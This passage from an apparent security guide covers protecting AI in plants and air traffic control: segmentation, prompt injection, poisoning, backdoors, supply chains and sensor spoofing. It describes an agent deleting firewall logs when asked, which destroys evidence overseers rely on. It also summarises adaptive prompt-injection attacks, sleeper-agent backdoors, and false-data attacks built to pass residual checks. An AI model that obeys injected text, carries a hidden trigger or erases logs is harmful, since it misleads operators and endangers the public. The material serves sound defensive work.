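The usual way to limit what can reach the AI is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and controlling what passes between them. Operators have done this for decades to contain faults. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, recommends drawing the boundaries around functions, separating control systems from safety systems, and letting each zone keep working if it loses its outside connections.

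A forecasting model for the water tank shows how data can leave a plant without opening a way in. The arrangement follows one in the UK NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which seven partner agencies helped to produce:

1. A historian inside the plant's network records the water level and the flow.
2. A one-way link copies those records to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office.
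3. The model reads the copy and produces a forecast.
4. An employee reads the forecast and sets the pumping schedule on the plant's own controls.

No outside system can open a connection to the plant. An attacker who takes over the model's server can read the copied data and falsify the forecast, but has no network route to the pump. CISA and its partners recommend this design for AI in operational technology and warn against giving an AI system permanent inbound access.

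Software settings can make a link one-way, but someone may change them by mistake. A data diode prevents this because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The UK NCSC warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. A malicious file travelling in the permitted direction will still arrive. An outbound diode will also pass on false readings from a sensor inside the plant, so it does not protect the model from them.

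A one-way link out of the plant suits an AI that advises, because a person carries the advice back. An AI that acts from outside the plant needs an inbound connection, even when each command needs approval. The operator can restrict that connection with a gateway that accepts only messages containing a pump number, "on" or "off", and a time. The NCSC recommends this kind of check, which admits only known-good formats and values. CISA and its partners also describe permissions for individual data points inside a controller, which would let a model write to the pump's start command but only read the alarm setting. Many older controllers can't enforce such permissions, so the gateway has to enforce them instead.

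A gateway can still pass a harmful command that is correctly written. "Pump 3 off" looks the same whether it is sensible or will empty the tank. Blocking the harmful command requires checking the state of the process, which an automatic override does.

The operator could instead run the model inside the plant, so that commands don't have to cross the boundary. But the supplier then needs a way to deliver updates, and some products stop working without an internet connection. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask suppliers early whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and that they insist on the right to switch AI features off.

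Segmentation also weakens over time. An engineer may carry a file between networks on a memory stick, or a technician may add a firewall exception for a repair and forget to remove it. CISA and its partners therefore treat segmentation as a policy to enforce and monitor continuously, and they warn against buying equipment that is secure only if nobody can reach it.

### Zero trust in a working plant

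Segmentation does little against an attacker who is already inside the zone they are targeting. Zero trust is a security approach that assumes this has happened. The system does not automatically trust users or devices on the internal network, and it checks access requests against identity, circumstances and risk.

Office versions of zero trust do not transfer directly to operational technology, and CISA and its partners call wholesale adoption "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers are decades old and can't check who is sending a command. A routine security scan can knock an old device offline. Locking a suspicious account, which is sensible in an office, might shut out a control-room operator who is trying to stop an accident. The agencies therefore require emergency accounts that bypass the normal controls, preferably short-lived and closely audited. They also generally put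 proving where a message came from above keeping it secret, because encryption can add delay and an expired encryption certificate could stop a process.

For an AI system, identity is the most useful part of this approach. CISA and its partners want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which actions the AI took. That identity should have only the permissions the AI needs for its job (least privilege).

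The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of an agent with too much access. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to discover because the logs show only a trusted agent doing its work. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because the attacker has no authority to take these actions and acts through a program that does. The guidance also warns against sharing keys between agents, leaving keys unchanged, and checking permissions only when an agent starts.

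Office and plant networks should also use separate accounts. CISA and its partners describe intruders who stole passwords in an office network and could have used them to move into OT where the two networks shared accounts. An AI system that uses data from both networks is safer with two accounts, with the plant account limited to reading, even though a single account would be more convenient.

Suppliers need access too, and the threat model for the arrivals tool showed how much an insider at a supplier could do. The agencies recommend opening a supplier's connection only for an agreed maintenance period and routing it through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point for remote users. The jump host requires a second proof of identity and can record the session. These measures would stop someone who tries a stolen supplier password outside that period, but not an engineer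 who delivers a corrupted model during an authorised visit.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. Network controls can't remove this weakness. If a maintenance manual, fault ticket or supplier's notice contains a sentence written as an instruction, the model may follow it. An attacker without access to the plant can exploit this by putting text where the model will read it, and many organisations accept tickets and email from almost anyone.

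Developers have reduced the problem but not solved it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody notices the failures first.

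Many developers also add defences around the model, such as warnings in its instructions or filters for suspicious text. These have often looked stronger in tests than they were. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, notes that most evaluations used a fixed set of hand-written attacks, whereas a real attacker rewords an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger attacks that adapt in this way get past defences. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), adaptive attacks have raised attack success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that work through the model itself.

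Defences outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, which suggests a true leak rate below about 1 in 5,000 for attacks like those in the test. But a program can search an answer for a known secret. Recognising a dangerous plant command is harder, because the same command may be safe an hour later.

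The *Adaptive Evaluation* experiment is closer to the control problem because its agents could take actions. It tested Progent, a program that checks each action an agent attempts against a set of rules. Across three simulated workplaces, attacks succeeded on average 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack was adapted to it. That adaptation was a single hand-written template, and the agent ran on a relatively weak model, so a persistent attacker might do better. Without Progent, the success rate was 58% in the messaging workplace and zero in the office one. *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences, likewise found that attacks worked much better on some tasks than on others, so an operator should test the tasks its own agent performs. It also found that defences built into the surrounding system were among those that still gave protection.

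These results favour limiting permissions over filtering text. There is reason to expect the same in a plant, because an attacker can get past a filter by finding one harmful wording it misses, whereas a limit on permissions holds whatever the wording. If an agent that reads fault tickets has no means of silencing an alarm, no ticket can make it do so, however many the attacker submits.

Some harmful requests also contain nothing suspicious for a filter to find. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an agent that installs software patches has permission to change almost any file. An insider politely asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which sounds like routine housekeeping. The agent does both, and deleting the logs destroys evidence. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would have prevented this. The agencies conclude that organisations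 should use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access.

Limiting an AI's permissions does not stop it from giving bad advice. In the hypothetical grid case from Thapa and colleagues, a tired operator operated the switch on the assistant's advice. Filters are still worth having as an extra layer, since they stop cruder attempts and can alert staff to an attack. But anyone who acts on a language model's summary of a procedure should first read the procedure itself, from a source the attacker could not have edited.

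### Applying the procedure to the arrivals tool

The procedure gives the following result for the current arrivals tool and for the proposed upgrade, which would send speeds directly to aircraft (all figures are illustrative):

| Action | Worst result under an attacker's control | Time to reverse it | Current tool | Upgraded tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a speed | The air traffic controller accepts it and two aircraft get too close | About two minutes after the pilot complies | Advise | Advise |
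| Send a speed to an aircraft | Two aircraft get too close without anyone having chosen the speed | About two minutes after the pilot complies | Never | Act with approval |
| Suppress a warning from another system about a closing gap | Nobody notices in time | None | Never | Never |
| Change the minimum gap, or the tool's own limits | Many pairs of aircraft get too close | Little or none | Never | Never |

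The two minutes come from the earlier example, in which the aircraft had one nautical mile to spare. An air traffic controller watching several aircraft may need much of that time to notice the problem and radio a correction. The supplier's version, which sends every speed unless someone objects, therefore fails the test. A version that waits for the controller to confirm each speed could pass, because a command would go unsent if the controller were distracted. The pilot's approval can't replace the controller's, because the pilot can't see the whole queue of aircraft.

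Small speed changes add up, so letting the tool make changes of up to 10 knots by itself, as the supplier might propose, could still bring aircraft too close together. If two aircraft start at the same speed and the tool speeds up the one behind by 10 knots, the spare mile lasts six minutes. If it also slows the one in front by 10 knots, the mile lasts three. After three such pairs of commands, the aircraft are closing at 60 knots and the mile lasts one minute. Each command is within the limit, as each MCAS activation was. A useful limit would have to apply to the gap between the aircraft, which separate equipment would calculate from radar. Until the supplier can show that such a check works, the tool should at most recommend changes for a person to approve. Even that may be too much at 200 recommendations an hour, or one every 18 seconds, because a person confirming them at that rate may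 stop looking closely.

These permissions determine which network connections each version of the tool needs. The current tool can receive one-way copies of the radar, broadcast and weather data and show its advice on a separate screen. It needs no connection back to the air traffic system and no route from the office network, which the criminal group used to get in. The upgraded tool needs a path to the aircraft, and the airport should put a gateway on that path that accepts only an aircraft's identity, a speed within a fixed range and the air traffic controller's confirmation. The confirmation must come from the controller's own workstation under the controller's own identity. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the tool could approve its commands. Staff should also be able to disconnect the path and keep using the tool for advice only.

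If the supplier also offers a language model that reads notices about closed runways and enters them into the tool, anyone who could plant text in a notice might influence every speed the tool recommends, even without access to the radar, the broadcasts or the tool. The model can draft the entry, but a person should compare it with the original notice and type it in.

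## Securing training data, models and updates

Narrow permissions limit what a corrupted model can do, but they don't prevent the corruption. An arrivals tool that is only allowed to advise can still give bad advice for years. The disgruntled engineer in the tool's threat model doesn't need to break into the airport, because the airport installs the engineer's work in an update from a trusted supplier.

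### Poisoning and backdoors

Anyone who can change a model's training examples can change its behaviour. The crudest kind of poisoning makes the model worse overall. If an attacker lowers the evening water use recorded in the tank's history, the demand model will forecast too little evening demand and schedule too little pumping. Staff have a fair chance of noticing, because the forecasts will be wrong every evening.

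A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with a harmful output and leaves the other data alone. Training fits the model to all the examples, so it learns the planted exception along with the normal task. In the arrivals tool, the trigger might be a particular flight number on a given runway in a north wind, and the harmful output might be a speed 30 knots too high for the aircraft behind.

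Ordinary validation is unlikely to catch this. Testers usually run the model on records it has not seen and count the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger occurs by chance in one situation in 10 million and that the test set contains 100,000 situations. The chance that the trigger appears in the test set at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

or 1%. Even then the testers would see one wrong answer in 100,000, which looks like an ordinary error. An attacker can also choose a combination that never occurs naturally, and create it when the time comes.

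### How much poison it takes, and how well detection works

Using more training data does not necessarily make a model harder to poison, because an attacker may not need to corrupt a fixed share of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text. With 250 such documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents did not reliably produce this effect.

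The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to a plant's forecasting model, because the model trains on sensor records and gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the percentage of records checked, since an operator who has checked 99.9% of 10 million records has left 10,000 unchecked.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

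Detection has worked better, though under favourable conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of similar models. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the classifier reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could raise an alarm during operation but could not be used to inspect a model beforehand. The researchers also planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker's might be harder to detect.

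*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by Microsoft researchers, that can look for a backdoor's trigger before a model is deployed. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of a model's training data and checks which ones cause suspicious changes inside the model. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without knowing them in advance. However, it needs the model's files, so operators who can reach a supplier's model only through the cloud can't use it. It is also built for language models and doesn't apply directly to a model that reads radar tracks. Operators should scan where they can, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and it matters more to control who can change the data and the model.

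### From data collection to installed update

For the water tank's demand model, the operator first decides which sensors and databases may supply training data. It helps to check their data against a source that an attacker would have to falsify separately, such as customers' water meters. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep training data under their own control and to manage who can view or change it, including suppliers who reach it from the cloud or from abroad. Gathering the data in one place is risky because a thief could use it to plan a more precise attack.

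Each batch of data needs a provenance record stating where the data came from, when, and who processed it. The record should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Access logs show who read or edited the data, provided that the people who can edit the data can't also edit the logs. If staff discover in June that someone has been falsifying readings since March, they can use these records to identify which versions of the model were trained on the false readings, instead of having to suspect every version. Neither the provenance records nor the logs can show that a reading was true when it was recorded.

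The strongest check at the training stage is to train the model twice. In reproducible training, the developer fixes the data, code, software versions and random numbers so that a second team can repeat the training on separate computers and compare hashes of the two models. If the hashes match, it would have been very hard for one engineer to alter the model in secret. This is practical for a demand model that trains in minutes. A large language model costs far too much to train twice, and small changes in the order in which processors add numbers can change the result. Reproducible training also can't reveal poisoned data, because both teams would reproduce the same backdoor.

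The finished model should come with a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into it. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask suppliers for this list and for where the models are hosted. The minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, but an AI bill of materials can usefully add the datasets and any base model the supplier started from. The list can get long, because the AI supply chain, as Thapa and colleagues describe it, includes labelling, preparation code, reference documents, cloud services, hardware and update channels. If attackers are reported to have corrupted a popular base model, an operator with a complete list can check within minutes whether its own products contain it. The list is reliable only if the supplier is honest, and it omits any AI tools that employees use without approval.

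Before delivery, the supplier computes the model file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. The plant checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. The signature should also cover the settings and the code that prepares the inputs, because changing litres to gallons could do as much harm as changing the model. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but it offers no protection if the file was already corrupt. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds learned that attackers had got into its build process and that about 18,000 customers had received malicious code in properly signed updates.

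Finally, the operator installs the update in stages. The new version can run beside the old one for a few weeks without affecting the pump, then take over in one district, then in the rest. The operator keeps the previous version ready for a rollback. Only authorised staff should be able to start a rollback, because an attacker who can reinstall an old signed version can bring back a flaw that the supplier has already fixed. A staged rollout can still miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears during the trial.

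### One supplier, many operators

All these safeguards may fail at a supplier that serves a whole industry. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create "common-mode risk", the risk that otherwise independent organisations fail together from one cause.

If 40 water companies each build their own demand model, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of corrupting each one, an average of 0.4 companies are affected per year. The chance that all 40 fail together is practically zero if the attacks are independent. If all 40 instead buy the model from one supplier, which also has a 1% chance per year of being corrupted, the average is still 0.4, but every company is hit at once, on average once every 100 years. That is much worse than 40 separate incidents, because no neighbouring company has engineers or water to spare.

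A specialist supplier may be better at security than a small waterworks. If it cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, the average would fall to 0.08 companies, and buying from it could be the right decision. The companies would still need a way to run their pumps without the supplier.

In an accident in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike spread quickly and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Operators can reduce this risk by agreeing to install each update on different days. But even a slow rollout wouldn't stop a backdoor set to activate on a certain date, so at least some of the protection has to come from equipment that doesn't contain the shared model. Early warning also helps, and CISA and its partners want AI suppliers to tell customers about conventional software flaws and any sign that a product can give improper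 advice or take inappropriate action.

### When a certified system needs an urgent fix

Delaying updates gives operators time to find a bad one, but it also leaves known flaws open. The conflict is sharpest in systems that need official approval, such as those in aviation, because the approval rests on evidence about one version and each change calls for new evidence. Learned models make this worse because retraining can change parameters throughout the model, and the old test results may no longer hold, whereas a programmer can often show that a code fix affects only one function.

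Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the part of the arrivals tool that reads weather messages, and that an attacker could use it to take over the tool. The airport lands 40 aircraft an hour with the tool and 34 without it, for 16 hours a day, so each day without the tool costs 96 landings. Full approval of a new version takes 90 days. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Option | Days running with the flaw | Landings lost or delayed | Other costs |
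|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool on until full approval | 90 | 0 | Attackers have three months to use a known flaw |
| Switch it off until full approval | 0 | 8,640 | Staff work without it for three months |
| Switch it off and fix it in 5 days under a pre-approved change plan | 0 | 480 | The supplier and regulator must agree the plan and tests beforehand |
| Switch it off and replace one separately approved component in 2 days | 0 | 192 | The supplier must design the parts to be separate and prove that they are |

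In a pre-approved change plan, the regulator agrees in advance which changes the supplier may make, which tests each must pass, and what happens if one fails. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Foreseeing the right changes is difficult. A plan also speeds up installation, and the disgruntled engineer could use it to install a backdoored model, which would pass the agreed tests. The plan should therefore keep the signature and the second team's check, and exclude any increase in the tool's authority.

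Separable components would suit the weather flaw best, because the supplier could replace the message reader without changing the model. They don't help when the flaw is in the model. They also require evidence that a fault in one part can't affect the others, which is expensive to produce once the product is finished.

Every option in the table that immediately removes the exposure involves switching the tool off. This is one of the best reasons to follow the recommendation from CISA and its partners that AI-enabled processes be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. An airport that can manage without the tool for a week can wait for a properly tested fix. Otherwise, it will be tempted to install an untested patch or keep running with the flaw. However, an attacker who only wants disruption might achieve it by publicising a flaw so that the operator switches the tool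 off.

### Old equipment and 1024-bit signatures

Signed updates are only as trustworthy as the signature scheme, and some old equipment may accept only RSA signatures with 1024-bit keys. RSA is a widely used scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge such signatures and to factor the keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

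The forgery built on a technique from September, which TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described as practical against 1024-bit keys and as lowering the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that DeepMind's agents cut the computing needed for one forgery from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391. Most of the saving came from better code, and none of it required the private key. With up to 300,000 cores, the calculation took 3.2 days, compared with five months for the earlier experiment.

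The attacker needs access to the service that signs with the key and must get it to sign about four billion chosen inputs, which would take about 15 months at 100 signatures a second. A supplier that issues a few updates a month should notice long before then if it logs and limits the use of its signing device. The attack as described also fails if the device computes the hash itself instead of accepting prepared data. DeepMind used a software imitation of a signing device, although the September group had used real hardware.

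An attacker could factor the key without access to the supplier, but Antipov reports an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years for one 1024-bit key. DeepMind's other result is a method that would share the preparatory work between keys. Preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key does now, and each key after that about a thirtieth as much, so breaking 30 keys would take roughly as much as breaking two does now. Nobody has yet implemented the method, but public factoring records are getting closer to 1024 bits. In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit key, the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

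A waterworks with old controllers can keep running them for now, but it shouldn't treat a 1024-bit signature as proof that an update is genuine. A state-sponsored group could plausibly afford to forge one, and one supplier key may protect thousands of devices. US standards have long barred new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allow systems to verify old ones, and a controller that trusts the old key for this purpose will also accept a new forgery. If the controller can't support a stronger scheme, the operator can have a separate computer check a modern signature first, and allow updates only from that computer. The operator then also has to lock or disconnect the controller's other update ports, or an attacker can bypass the check.

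Replacement equipment may need to last 20 years, long enough for quantum computers to threaten longer RSA keys as well. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). In November, Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new US quantum-resistant standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the standards themselves than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), remains confident in the standards and wants critical systems to be the first to adopt them.

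CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining cryptographic schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. The last recommendation is probably the most valuable to a buyer of pumps or controllers, because a device with a permanently fixed signature check can only use the scheme its designers chose. The purchase contract should therefore require a secure way to change both the key and the scheme.

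## Checking that sensor data are true

A model from an honest supplier, with a valid signature and no backdoor, can still give dangerous advice if its inputs are false. Suppose the arrivals tool reads a gap of seven nautical miles between two aircraft that are really four apart. The minimum is three, so the tool recommends speeding up the aircraft behind, which would be right if the gap were seven miles. If the tool aims for a reading of four miles, the true gap shrinks to one.

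If an attacker falsifies the sensor data sent to an AI model, testing the model again would find nothing wrong with it. The same false value may also reach the people and systems that might have caught the error. *The Imperative of AI in Aviation Cybersecurity* (Carnaroli, 2026) describes how an error would pass at once to the pilots, the automation and air traffic control if an attacker corrupted an aircraft's altimeter setting, the air-pressure value that makes its altitude reading correct.

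### Signals without proof of origin

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. Aviation is exposed to it because many of its radio signals carry no proof of who sent them. Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and velocity through a system called ADS-B. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), these messages have no encryption or authentication (proof of who sent a message and that nobody altered it). Authenticated versions are still at the research stage, partly because they would have to work with existing equipment.

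An attacker can delete, alter or invent ADS-B messages. Deletion alone is easy to notice because it leaves gaps in an aircraft's track, as *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) points out. Altered and invented messages are harder to spot, and the radio equipment needed to send them is cheap and widely available.

The position inside a genuine message can also be false, because the aircraft usually gets it from satellite navigation such as GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, which are weak when they arrive, and spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. IATA, the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). Crews usually notice jamming immediately, but a spoofed receiver can show a false position without any warning.

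Text messages between pilots and the ground have a similar weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that limited authentication and encryption leave these messages open to interception and spoofing. An attacker could, for example, send a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance. A gateway can't stop someone with a transmitter from sending a forged speed to the pilot, so the upgraded arrivals tool would also need an authenticated link to the aircraft.

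Even the equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision relies partly on signals it can't verify. CISA's January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describes two weaknesses that researchers had reported. In the first, for which the advisory listed no mitigation, false signals could make non-existent aircraft appear on displays and might trigger unnecessary instructions to manoeuvre. The second could disable such instructions on aircraft with older transponders, but newer equipment fixes it. Both attacks worked in a laboratory, but CISA thought them unlikely outside one and knew of no real use. An airport can still treat collision avoidance as a valuable backup, but it should allow for the possibility that an attacker who can falsify radio signals could interfere with it.

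### How common interference has become

Using data from aircraft recorders, IATA's data-sharing programme found 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure may rise as late data arrive. The rate seems to have levelled off at about twice its 2021 level.

These figures are of little use for measuring spoofing, because IATA is still developing a way to identify it in the recordings. The evidence on spoofing comes mainly from incident reports. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reports that recorded incidents of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming. Part of either increase could be due to crews getting better at recognising and reporting interference.

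The trend also varies by place. Latvia recorded 379 cases of GPS interference in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November. EASA's (2026) list of the main areas affected in the week to 25 November has 43 entries, including the regions around Warsaw, Bangkok and Delhi.

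IATA says military forces are the biggest source of deliberate interference serious enough to disable equipment. An airport can therefore receive false positions even when nobody is targeting it, so the threat model for the arrivals tool should include distant military transmitters as well as vandals.

The effects can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that exposed receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so it could still be broadcasting a wrong position when it reaches the airport's airspace.

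Spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. The FAA still can't monitor all such threats in real time and can investigate only after someone reports an incident. Officials told GAO that budgets were a key obstacle. The US Transportation Department has accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, but for now airports can't rely on the FAA to warn them in time.

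### Comparing the measurements

If no single signal is trustworthy, the natural check is to compare several. Power companies have done this for decades through state estimation. A control centre collects more meter readings than it needs, finds the state of the grid that fits them best, and calculates what each meter should have read in that state. The difference between the actual and expected readings is called the residual, and a large one suggests a bad reading.

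In the simplified linear form that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed, the readings follow the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown quantities, and e the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The control centre computes an estimate x̂, giving more weight to more accurate meters, and raises an alarm if

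‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left side is the overall size of the residuals, and τ is a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but gives more false alarms.

The arrivals tool has a much simpler version of the problem, with one unknown, the gap between two aircraft. Suppose the airport has three sources for it: radar, the aircraft's broadcasts, and a set of ground receivers that locate each aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches them. If the three are equally accurate, the best estimate is their average. The true gap is four miles in every row below (all figures are illustrative):

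| Case | Radar | Broadcasts | Ground receivers | Average | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings true | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One false | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | −1, 2, −1 |
| All three false | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two false, radar authenticated | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | −2, 1, 1 |

The check works well when only one reading is false. If the broadcasts are false, they have the largest residual, and removing them brings the estimate back to four miles. When all three readings are false, the residuals are as small as when all three are true, so the tool estimates seven miles and no alarm sounds.

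Small errors can also get through. If the alarm sounds only when a source differs from the average by more than one mile, an attacker can add 1.5 miles to one of three sources without triggering it, which raises the average by half a mile. Liu and colleagues analysed attacks that exploit this tolerance in power grids and found that the errors could be larger in large systems.

### Errors that fit the system's own model

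The row with three false readings is an example of a general result. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker can change the estimate by any amount c without changing the residuals, provided that the false readings differ from the true ones by exactly Hc. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. In other words, the attacker changes every affected reading by the amount it would have changed if the grid really were in the false state. The check tests whether the readings agree with each other, and these do.

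An attacker who controls more readings than the system has to spare can always do this. The arrivals tool has three readings and one unknown, so it has two to spare, and the attacker needs all three. In a power grid the attacker may need far fewer, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that controlling ten was usually enough to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. The total number of meters is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect any particular part of the grid.

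The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, though an intruder can learn it over time. The attacker also has to alter either the meters, which are often in guarded substations, or their readings on the way to the control centre. The simulations used the simplified linear model, which becomes less accurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues also thought that experienced operators might notice something odd.

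Researchers are still working on how to detect false sensor data. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for missing noise in false data generated with deep learning. The idea also applies to the arrivals tool, since three real instruments would rarely all read exactly 7.00. But an attacker who knows about such a test can try to add realistic noise.

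### Protecting a well-chosen set of measurements

A more dependable defence is to make some readings very hard to falsify, so that the attacker can change only the others. If the protected readings are enough to determine all the unknowns, the system's model can use them to predict every other reading. Any false data will then disturb the residuals, though a small disturbance can still fall below the threshold.

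The arrivals tool needs only one protected reading because it has only one unknown. The test grid has about 300 unknowns, so full protection would require protecting at least 300 meters, more than a quarter of the total. Which meters are protected matters as much as how many, since 300 meters in one region would leave the rest of the grid undetermined. An operator who can't afford full protection can start with the quantities that the most dangerous commands depend on, which the authority table already lists.

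Protecting a reading does little good if the software then rejects it. In the last row of the table, the authenticated radar correctly reads four while the other two sources read seven. The residuals show the conflict, but the radar has the largest one. A common way to clean up bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and try again. Here, that would remove the only true reading and leave two false ones that agree perfectly. A majority vote would also reject the true reading.

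The tool should therefore never let unprotected sources overrule a protected one. It should also report the disagreement instead of averaging the readings to six miles. Collision-avoidance systems already have a way to do this. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes trackers that can give the next stage either a single best estimate or a distribution over possible positions. An air traffic controller who sees "four miles by radar, seven by broadcast" has a reason to be careful, and automatic limits can respond to the same conflict.

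### Choosing between the checks

Protected measurements are one of several options, and each lets through something different:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Messages that an outsider forged or altered | A genuine device that reports a false reading, or an attacker who has its key | Few, mostly from expired keys or faulty equipment | High where many owners must replace equipment together |
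| Independent physical sensors | False readings from one source, whatever the cause | Attacks that affect all the sources | Moderate, because honest sensors differ slightly | High to install and maintain |
| Plausibility limits | Impossible values and sudden jumps | Slow or small changes | Few if the limits are wide | Low |
| Learned anomaly detectors | Unusual patterns that nobody wrote a rule for | Attacks that resemble normal traffic | Often many | Moderate, plus staff time to investigate |

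Authentication proves where a message came from, but not that it is true. If a spoofed GPS receiver gives an aircraft a position three miles from its real one, the aircraft will broadcast the false position, and a digital signature on that broadcast would still be valid. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) distinguishes authentication from location verification, which checks the claimed position. Radar can verify location, so it helps against both forged broadcasts and spoofed receivers.

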